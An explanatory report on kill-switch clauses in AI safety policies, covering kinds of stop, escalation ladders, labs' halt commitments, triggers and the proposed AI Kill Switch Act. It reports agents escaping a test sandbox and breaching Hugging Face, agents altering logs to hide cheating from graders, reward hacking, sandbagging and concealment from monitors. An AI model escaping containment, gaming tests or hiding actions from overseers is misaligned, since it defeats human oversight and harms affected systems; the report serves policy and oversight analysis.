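# Kill-Switch Clauses in AI Safety Policies: Design, Triggers and Escalation

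## What is a kill-switch clause, and what is it meant to do?

A kill-switch clause is a provision that requires or permits an immediate stop of an AI system when stated conditions are met. It may appear in a statute, a contract or a frontier safety policy, the document in which a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does about them. The worst case drafters have in mind is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Most cases are more ordinary, such as a customer using a model to break into computers, or an agent (a model connected to tools that let it send emails, run code or move money) doing something nobody asked for.

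The term "kill switch" came into serious use in American politics in 2026. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. In November, California's governor published the advice of an expert panel, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel wanted state officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. It also wanted developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The Arizona Daily Star calls "kill switch" a catch-all for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by AI agents. Such a broad term is of little use to an engineer who has to follow a policy, because it covers at least four different acts.

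### Four kinds of stop

A runtime stop, the sense of "kill switch" closest to engineering, halts a model or agent that is already running. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which presents a benchmark for such mechanisms, defines an AI kill switch as one that halts a task in progress before any harmful action completes. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product of this type, described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An operator can choose the scope of the stop, meaning how much it halts: a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. A runtime stop can prevent further harmful acts, but it cannot reverse those already completed. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment if the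 agent has already sent the instruction to another system.

An access suspension withdraws a model from some or all of its users while the developer keeps it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A suspension can prevent harm that comes through users, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke out of an internal test a month later and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because those agents had no outside users. A suspension also does not remove abilities that other models have, and Anthropic argued at the time that other public models could do comparable things.

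Developers can also intervene earlier with a training pause, which halts a training run but allows it to resume later. In April 2026, Anthropic froze the production environments it uses for reinforcement learning. Such a pause keeps a model from acquiring more abilities or unwanted behaviors while people investigate. It doesn't affect models that have finished training and been deployed.

A development halt is a decision not to build or release a model while the developer cannot reduce its risks enough. Some policies tie this decision to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, measured by tests, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the threshold it labels Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The Seoul commitments,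 which leading developers made in 2024, rest on the same idea. A halt can prevent harms that no later measure would contain, because the dangerous system is never built or never released. It is useless against an incident in progress, because the model already exists and the decision to halt requires test results and deliberation.

Some policies treat these acts separately. In an older version of its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold and, separately, for restricting access in safety emergencies that nothing else could mitigate. The reviewers still marked the policy down because the procedures were only promised and most of the responses were generic. The distinction matters because a company can keep every promise about halting development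 and still have no procedure for dealing with an agent loose on its network.

### Where the idea comes from, and why "switch" misleads

The idea of a kill switch comes from machinery. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* traces it to emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical plants that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The international standard for ordinary machines, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and, in wording also used in ISO (1996), "shall override all other functions". It complements other protective measures rather than replacing them. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency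 stop would not reduce the risk.

The legal scholar Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that talk of switches and buttons wrongly treats stopping as a single mechanical act, even for a simple machine. His first example is an escalator with a red stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they show that stopping a machine depends on whether people use the button as well as on having one.

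Software is also physically hard to stop because its parts are in several places. Perez lists six sites at which people can interrupt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. Instructions already issued may still go through after the provider stops the model from producing anything new, and someone can restart the agent's program elsewhere if the customer shuts down its server. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains in an article carried by the Arizona Daily Star that the program around the model (the harness) can replace a blocked model with a rival company's. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That could be true only of an agent whose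 harness has spread to unknown machines. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the same article that, for a building or data centre, a stop could be as trivial as pulling a plug.

Most of the cases that a developer's policy must cover lie between those extremes. In these cases, Perez observes, people can still stop an action whatever the model produces. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a conventional program that holds the account sends the email, so people can stop it by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice in guidance reported by Gulf News. It says emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, since ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.

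Perez also uses incident data to support his claim that stopping an AI system takes more than engineering. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and kept 1,213 incidents for analysis. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Among the 241 stops, technical switches built into the system were the least common of five mechanisms, behind companies' own decisions, infrastructure operators, courts and government agencies. In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal or institutional authority. That figure is partly due to Perez's rule of counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, a group that includes driverless cars and robots, where 30 cases lacked the technical means and only 5 lacked the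 authority. These are the systems that worry drafters most, and they still need better technical means of stopping them.

### What a stop rule has to settle

Perez replaces the switch with four questions. One, which he calls "technical affordances", is what people can technically stop, at which site, how fast, and what damage the stop itself would do. On an escalator, people can stop the motor immediately. For an AI agent, the answer depends on the site and on whether the system reaches a safe state, meaning that it has stopped and the stop itself causes no further harm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state but does not define the term.

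Interruption authority covers who may stop the system, under what conditions and over whose objection. Anyone beside an escalator may press its stop button. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the case of an agent built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the decision. Someone with permission to stop a system may still choose not to. Vermeer doubts that a company would shut down a data centre, interrupting every other customer's work there, if it owed no damages for leaving the rogue agent running.

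A rule must also specify the trigger, the condition or evidence that sets off a stop or an escalation step. Smoke from an escalator is a clear trigger, but a log showing that an agent opened an unexpected file needs interpretation, because the cause could be an attack or a badly worded task. Perez distinguishes the trigger from epistemic standing, which concerns whose knowledge counts when someone proposes, checks or disputes a stop. For example, a bank may notice that an agent is misbehaving long before the model's developer does. Under the EU act, the bank must then suspend its own use and notify others, but the act gives it no say over whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

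The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Anthropic had the technical means to cut access and used them, but whether the company or the government should have the authority to do so remained in dispute. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Their underlying disagreement was over who should have the final say on a model's safety. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds the same gaps in lawmakers' proposals, which leave unclear who may act, what would be shut off and what would justify it.

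After a shutdown, somebody must also preserve the records, find out what the system did, repair what can be repaired and decide when it may run again. Machine designers settled a small part of this long ago. ISO (2015) requires an emergency stop to hold until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. Perez uses aviation as a fuller model. When the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it acted at once, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban only in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before flying again.

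The kill-switch metaphor is a poor guide to drafting, but clauses can still be written, because a text can name sites, people and evidence. Perez wants a layered set of duties in which the firms controlling each site must keep the ability to stop and must use it when ordered, so he is not arguing against such clauses. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown as covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures, from stopping the model's output to shutting the system down. Perez notes that neither bill specifies the order in which its measures should be taken.

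### The ladder and the emergency stop

Order is the business of an escalation ladder, an ordered series of responses or approvals, each more severe or more senior than the last. Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. A plain ladder for it could run as follows:

1. Log: monitoring software records that the agent tried to open a payroll file.
2. Alert: after another attempt, the software pages the engineer on duty.
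3. Restrict: the engineer removes the agent's permission to change records or send payments.
4. Suspend: the agent keeps probing, so a manager pauses it while colleagues check its recent actions.
5. Shut down: the head of security ends the program, revokes its credentials and stops the other agents that share its setup.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a series of escalating measures for AI platforms: limiting how fast a customer may send requests (throttling), suspending the customer, retiring a model version and, under catastrophic conditions, terminating the platform. According to the same paper, Anthropic's usage policy moves from throttling to suspension to termination.

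Escalation ladders suit cases where the evidence is uncertain. In one of Perez's scenarios, an assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable-looking steps, none of which would justify a shutdown. A ladder lets people gather information and does little damage if their suspicion proves wrong. In another scenario, an agent liquidates its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. There, the harm becomes irreversible while people work through the ladder's steps.

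An emergency stop exists so that someone can skip the steps that an escalation ladder requires people to follow in order. A policy that contains both, without a rule for which takes priority, can require the engineer on duty to stop the agent immediately and also to get a manager's approval first. Vermeer says in the article carried by the Arizona Daily Star that whoever pulls a kill switch wants to pull it quickly, but also wants to be fairly sure that it is necessary.

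OpenAI's new procedure tries to satisfy both wishes. Axios reports that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. They must therefore pause it if they are still unsure, but a half-hour delay would be too long to save the investor. OpenAI says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the July breach of Hugging Face, which would have left ample time, though this is the company's own reconstruction of an incident it already understood.

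A provisional stop lets someone halt the system at once on limited evidence, without the prior senior approval that an escalation ladder requires. A more senior person or body then reviews the stop and decides whether to confirm or lift it, a step called ratification. The stop lapses if they don't confirm it within a fixed time. Provisional stops lead to more interruptions that turn out to have been unnecessary.

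## What have AI labs promised to stop?

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to stop work on models they could not make safe. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories of these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them.

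*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Fortune presented the commitments as a kill switch, but its article, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch' to prevent Terminator-style risks* (Sloan, 2024), describes a halt to developing the most advanced models once they pass certain risk thresholds. The commitments do not explicitly require a company to switch off a model that people are already using. A generous reader could infer this duty from the promise to "further develop and deploy" systems only while the remaining risks stay below the thresholds, but the text gives no procedure for it.

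Sloan also pointed out that the agreement had no legal force, defined no specific thresholds and did not apply to competitors who had not signed. The agreement lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Anthropic made such a change in 2026.

### What the policies halt

Four more companies later joined the commitments, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It quoted each company's passages on nine shared elements, such as capability thresholds and rules for updating the policy. Nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI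 and the Korean company Naver had conditions only for deployment, NVIDIA and the start-up Magic had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

These counts record whether a passage exists, but the passages vary a great deal. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not define when a pause is necessary. Naver writes that "in theory" there may be cases where it should not deploy a system. G42, an Emirati company, is more exact. It must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the required safeguards for users, and must pause further development if it cannot achieve the required security against theft of the model. Magic promises to halt development, even without proof of danger, if its models pass a set score on a coding benchmark before it has finished building its tests for dangerous capabilities.

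The table below compares seven of the larger developers. The Anthropic row follows version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. The OpenAI row covers version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which Perez still treated as current in October 2026. The Google DeepMind row combines Perez's reading of version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, with wording that METR quoted from version 3.0. The remaining rows rest on METR's quotations from December 2025. If a clause doesn't name who decides, the company may still assign the decision elsewhere in its policy.

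| Developer | What it halts | At what point | Who decides | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Development and deployment | A model can automate AI research, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or knows that its competitors have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | "will delay" in those two situations; "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
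| OpenAI | Deployment, and development at a higher threshold | High capability without sufficient safeguards; Critical capability until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | "do not deploy"; "halt further development" |
| Google DeepMind | Deployment | Remaining risk is unacceptable before launch | Clause names nobody | Version 3.0 gives examples of acceptable risk, with no express order to halt |
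| Meta | Release, and development at a higher threshold | Model gives significant help towards a catastrophic scenario; model uniquely enables one | Clause names nobody | "Do not release"; "will stop development" |
| Microsoft | Development and deployment | Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Clause names nobody | "will pause" |
| Amazon | Deployment | Model reaches a critical threshold and safeguards prove inadequate | Clause names nobody | "will not deploy" |
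| xAI | Deployment | Test results miss a numerical limit | Clause names nobody | A pass mark, within procedures that xAI "may utilize" |

Anthropic's conditions are the most elaborate. They apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one associated with doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost,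 Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but "will not necessarily delay".

These provisions do not cover a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so even the two firm promises could fail to take effect.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones, although its duty to halt does not mention competitors. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The internal Safety Advisory Group can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones, but it cannot overrule those decisions. The duty to halt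 ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard, although a separate provision requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that did not meet stricter controls and, as Perez notes, continued development.

Google DeepMind describes when it would accept a risk rather than when it would stop. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, one example of an acceptable risk was a model whose security matched that of other models with similar capabilities. The standard therefore depends partly on what other developers do. If the whole industry had poor security, a model with equally poor security could pass.

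Meta's policy contains something close to a provisional stop. If a model appears to uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, the company will pause development while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. If such barriers exist, Meta adds the new scenario to its policy and reassesses the model. If they don't, development stays paused until Meta has found adequate mitigations. However, the passage quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets no deadline for the investigation and assigns nobody to confirm or lift the pause.

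The other three companies' clauses are shorter. Microsoft's pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", which could take a week or several years. Amazon will withhold a model until it has found and added the further safeguards it needs. xAI sets numerical limits. A system must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders could check such limits more easily than words like "sufficient", but a precise limit can still be lenient, and a system that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time on MASK would pass.

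### Does any policy cover a model that is already running?

Most of these clauses apply before a launch. Perez examined the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies and an older, general standard from Microsoft, and argues that none of them treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment. He also says that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies make no provision for a model that is already running.

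The Anthropic text largely supports him. A company can "delay" only what has not yet happened, so the two firm promises cannot cover withdrawing a model from its users. The looser sentence about pausing "development and/or deployment" might cover a withdrawal, but there Anthropic promises only to consider it. The policy has one other route to withdrawal. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and explain whether it believes their benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide on any deployment plans that follow. They could withdraw a model at that point, but the reviews are too infrequent to help an engineer who is watching an agent misbehave.

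An earlier version of the same policy did cover released models. Under version 2.2, which METR quotes, Anthropic had to act promptly if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once. It could use interim measures such as blocking some responses. If those failed, it "will de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one, and it could bring the model back after meeting the standard. This was an access suspension with a trigger, a short escalation ladder, a fallback for users and a condition for return. The company also promised to rehearse its emergency procedures. Version 3.4 contains neither the withdrawal clause nor the promise to rehearse.

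OpenAI's framework covers agents that the company uses only internally if they represent a substantial advance in capability, so it could apply to agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But it relies on assessing such agents before use and containing them, for example with closed software environments and restricted permissions. Perez observes that these measures block the channels through which a misaligned model could do harm but do not interrupt the model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responders is newer than the framework.

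Google DeepMind reassesses models after release. Version 3.0 of its safety policy required a new risk assessment when a later version of a model gained meaningful new capabilities, because the earlier reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. But Perez finds only one response to an unacceptable risk in version 3.1, withholding deployment, and the company makes that decision before releasing a model.

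His conclusion is less certain beyond those three companies, because he did not examine the policies of Meta, Amazon or xAI, or Microsoft's newer Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft's framework is the most likely exception. In it, Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment", where "deployment" could mean either releasing a model or keeping it in use. If it means keeping it in use, Microsoft has promised to withdraw a live model whose risks it cannot mitigate. The framework also provides for monitoring customers' use for abuse and for channels for reporting serious incidents, so Microsoft would at least have a way to learn that a live model had become dangerous.

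Amazon lists procedures for escalating reported incidents and fixing them rapidly, including newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards. These procedures cover repairing live models, not shutting them down. xAI words its pass marks as "maintaining" low rates of dangerous answers, which suggests that the limits still apply after launch. For Meta, the decision whether to release a model may matter more than any later clause, because it has published some of its models for download and cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

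Microsoft's 2022 standard is the only one in Perez's sample that explicitly discusses interruption. Developers must describe how they would roll a system back and how long the change would take to reach every place the system runs. If evidence shows that a system is not fit for its purpose, discontinuing it is one permitted response. Perez objects that the standard assumes a system can be interrupted but doesn't require anyone to build in that ability.

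A company may be able to stop its models even if its policy lacks a kill-switch clause. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, four months after its rewritten policy took effect, because of a government order. Companies may also have unpublished emergency procedures. But a written commitment strengthens the position of staff who must act against a profitable product, and outsiders can hold a company only to published rules.

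### How far the wording binds

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, graded the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern their decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* presents the resulting 780 grades, each with supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

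A commitment to pause AI development should have an "if-then" form. A company should pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards. It should commit in advance that, if the sign appears and it cannot meet the standard, it will pause development or deployment until it can. For example, a company might say that if a model reaches a set score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, its filters must block 99% of attempts to get help with such weapons. If the model reaches that score and the filters block only 90%, the company must pause without further debate about what counts as adequate.

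Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%.

The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a definition, even a company that says it "will pause" has no fixed point at which it must do so. The researchers also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

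These results seem to conflict with METR's count of halt conditions in eight or nine of twelve policies because the two exercises measured different things. METR credited a policy with an element if it contained a relevant passage, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the policy against what a company in a mature high-risk industry would put in writing. The researchers acknowledge that this is a demanding standard for a young field, and their grades required subjective judgment. They graded only documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its grade suggests. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so the 34% grade does not apply to the company's current policy.

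Vague wording leaves a company room to use tests and safeguards that nobody has invented yet. It also reduces legal exposure under laws such as California's SB 53, which penalizes companies for violating their own policies. A company that promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise by continuing.

### The cost of stopping alone

Even a precise promise may not be credible if keeping it would badly hurt the developer's business. A developer that halts a leading model may lose customers and staff to its rivals, while everyone benefits from the reduced risk, including the rivals that carried on. Each developer could therefore prefer that all of them stop and still refuse to stop first.

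According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped it. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

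Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that prescribing a list of controls for future capabilities was too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. It had hoped that its policy would prompt similar ones and eventually shape industry standards or laws. In a blog post quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026), the company said that only some of those hopes had come true.

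Suppose that two labs are each about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. If both proceed, the combined risk is just under 4%. If one lab stops and the other carries on unchanged, the risk falls to 2%, so stopping alone makes the world safer. Anthropic's conclusion that a lab could make the world less safe by pausing alone follows only if the pause raises the other lab's risk from 2% to above roughly 4%. This could happen if the careful lab had been setting standards that its rival felt it had to match, or producing safety research that its rival used. The argument is plausible but untested. The policy contains no estimate of such an effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

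Critics focused less on this reasoning than on the fact that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, credited the company with announcing openly and in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but held that it had still broken promises and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future agreements. In a second post, he called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because its central requirement is a strong argument and Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He also cited Peter Wildeford, who thought that if Anthropic did not meet its own industry recommendations, at least while it was ahead, voluntary self-governance would largely have failed.

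People dispute whether Anthropic had made a binding promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post, an advocate of the change who took significant responsibility for it pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author conceded that readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them in this way.

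Both accounts can be true. The written policy allowed revision, and employees may have described it as firmer than it was. The current rules also allow revision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. A company facing a costly halt could therefore remove the duty to halt and publish the change only on the day it takes effect. The need for board approval and the likely public criticism make this harder, but they constrain the company less than a rule it could not change by itself.

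Anthropic has since stated more clearly, in version 3.1 of its policy, that it is free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, according to its page of policy updates. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The decision is evidence against the view that a leading lab will never accept the disadvantages of stopping. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do under a different chief executive or greater financial pressure, which is when a written commitment would be most useful.

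The competitive argument is also much weaker for short stops. Pausing a flagship model's development for six months could change which company leads the industry. Suspending one agent for an hour while an engineer reads its logs gives rivals almost no advantage, and the company avoids a serious incident if the suspicion proves right. A lab could therefore refuse to promise a long unilateral halt, for the reasons Anthropic gives, and still commit to immediate runtime stops and brief access suspensions.

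## What should set off a stop, and how much evidence is enough?

If a policy promises to stop an agent immediately, it must also specify what triggers the stop, or the engineer on duty can't act on it. Drafters can choose from five kinds of trigger: a capability threshold that a model crosses in testing, dangerous behaviour, harm, the failure of a safeguard, and an order from outside the company. Stopping earlier can prevent more harm, but the evidence is usually weaker. Waiting for solid evidence can mean stopping only after the damage is done.

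### Five kinds of trigger

Most of the labs' halt conditions are based on capability thresholds, which a model can cross before its developer releases it or even finishes training it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass it, so that authorities can plan.

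Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators suspect that some tasks are impossible. If all 198 are, the highest score possible without cheating is 78%, too low to trigger a policy with a threshold of 80%. A model can also score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or above it by cheating. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it.

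Dangerous behaviour is a later trigger because it appears only once the system is running, but it can still come before any harm. An agent might open files without authorisation, switch off its own logging, or contact machines outside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it is supposed to work. Companies detect such behaviour with security logs and with monitors, often other language models, that read an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's new list of behaviours that require escalation includes unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries.

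People can misjudge such evidence even when the alarm is correct. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through a service meant for downloading software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The alarm was real and they knew its source, so they probably misjudged how much harm could follow.

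Agents can also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI found that the models involved sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. That depended on keeping those logs out of the agents' reach, which a policy based on behaviour should require.

Harm is the easiest trigger to justify, because investigators can count deaths, financial losses or stolen files, but it is also the last to fire. Perez argues that courts and agencies can stop a system once the harm is visible, but that they deal badly with small harms that somebody should interrupt before they add up, and with catastrophes that unfold too fast for officials to build a record. The people who see the harm may also have no access to the system causing it. Hugging Face detected and stopped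 the intrusion without knowing that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

The failure of a safeguard can be a useful early warning, because it may come before anyone exploits it. A user may find a way past the filter that blocks advice on weapons, or a thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Companies look for such failures through security logs, user reports, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a safeguard can fail without anybody noticing. Agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's software-download service on 26 June, and the company discovered this on 5 July, after the service had crashed. Even prompt discovery has limited value when weights are stolen, because the developer can shut down its own copies and close the leak but cannot stop the thief's copy.

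An outside order can arrive at any time. The company needs to check only that the order is genuine and what it covers, so whoever issues the order determines the quality of the evidence behind it. Perez notes that the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding in its June order to Anthropic. The order still led to a fast stop, and Anthropic restored full access after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards.

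### How the AI Kill Switch Act defines an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a useful drafting example because it combines several of these triggers in one definition. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following would count:

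- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

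The bill gives four examples of loss of control. A system might disobey instructions in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. It might change its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the category for deaths and damage requires harm, and its precise thresholds leave a gap. An accident that killed nine people and cost $90 million would not meet them, though it might still qualify as loss of control, which has no minimum level of harm.

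The loss-of-control category has the opposite problem, because its four examples are only illustrations and any pursuit of an unintended goal could count. OpenAI reports that every current frontier language model engages in reward hacking, meaning that it finds unintended ways to score well on a task. Read literally, the bill would cover a customer's coding agent that copies an answer from the internet when it was supposed to work it out. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a national shutdown over copied code is unlikely. But the company would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and officials could receive thousands of trivial reports.

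The definition also leaves out dangerous test scores, however high, and theft of the weights by outsiders, although it covers a system that gains access to its own weights. Leaving out theft matters less than it seems to, since an order to the developer could not shut down a stolen copy. But an order could still force a careless company to take its servers offline while it fixed the security flaw.

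### The exclusion for tests

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". A draft dated 13 July 2026 contained this exclusion, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had compromised Hugging Face during an internal test. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after that disclosure and cited the breach as a reason for it.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new emergency power. Anadolu Agency says only that the breach would not necessarily have activated the law. The bill's text leaves some room for argument. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left that environment by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers. But it does not define "other structured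 testing", so a company could argue that everything its agents did while attempting a test question was part of the test.

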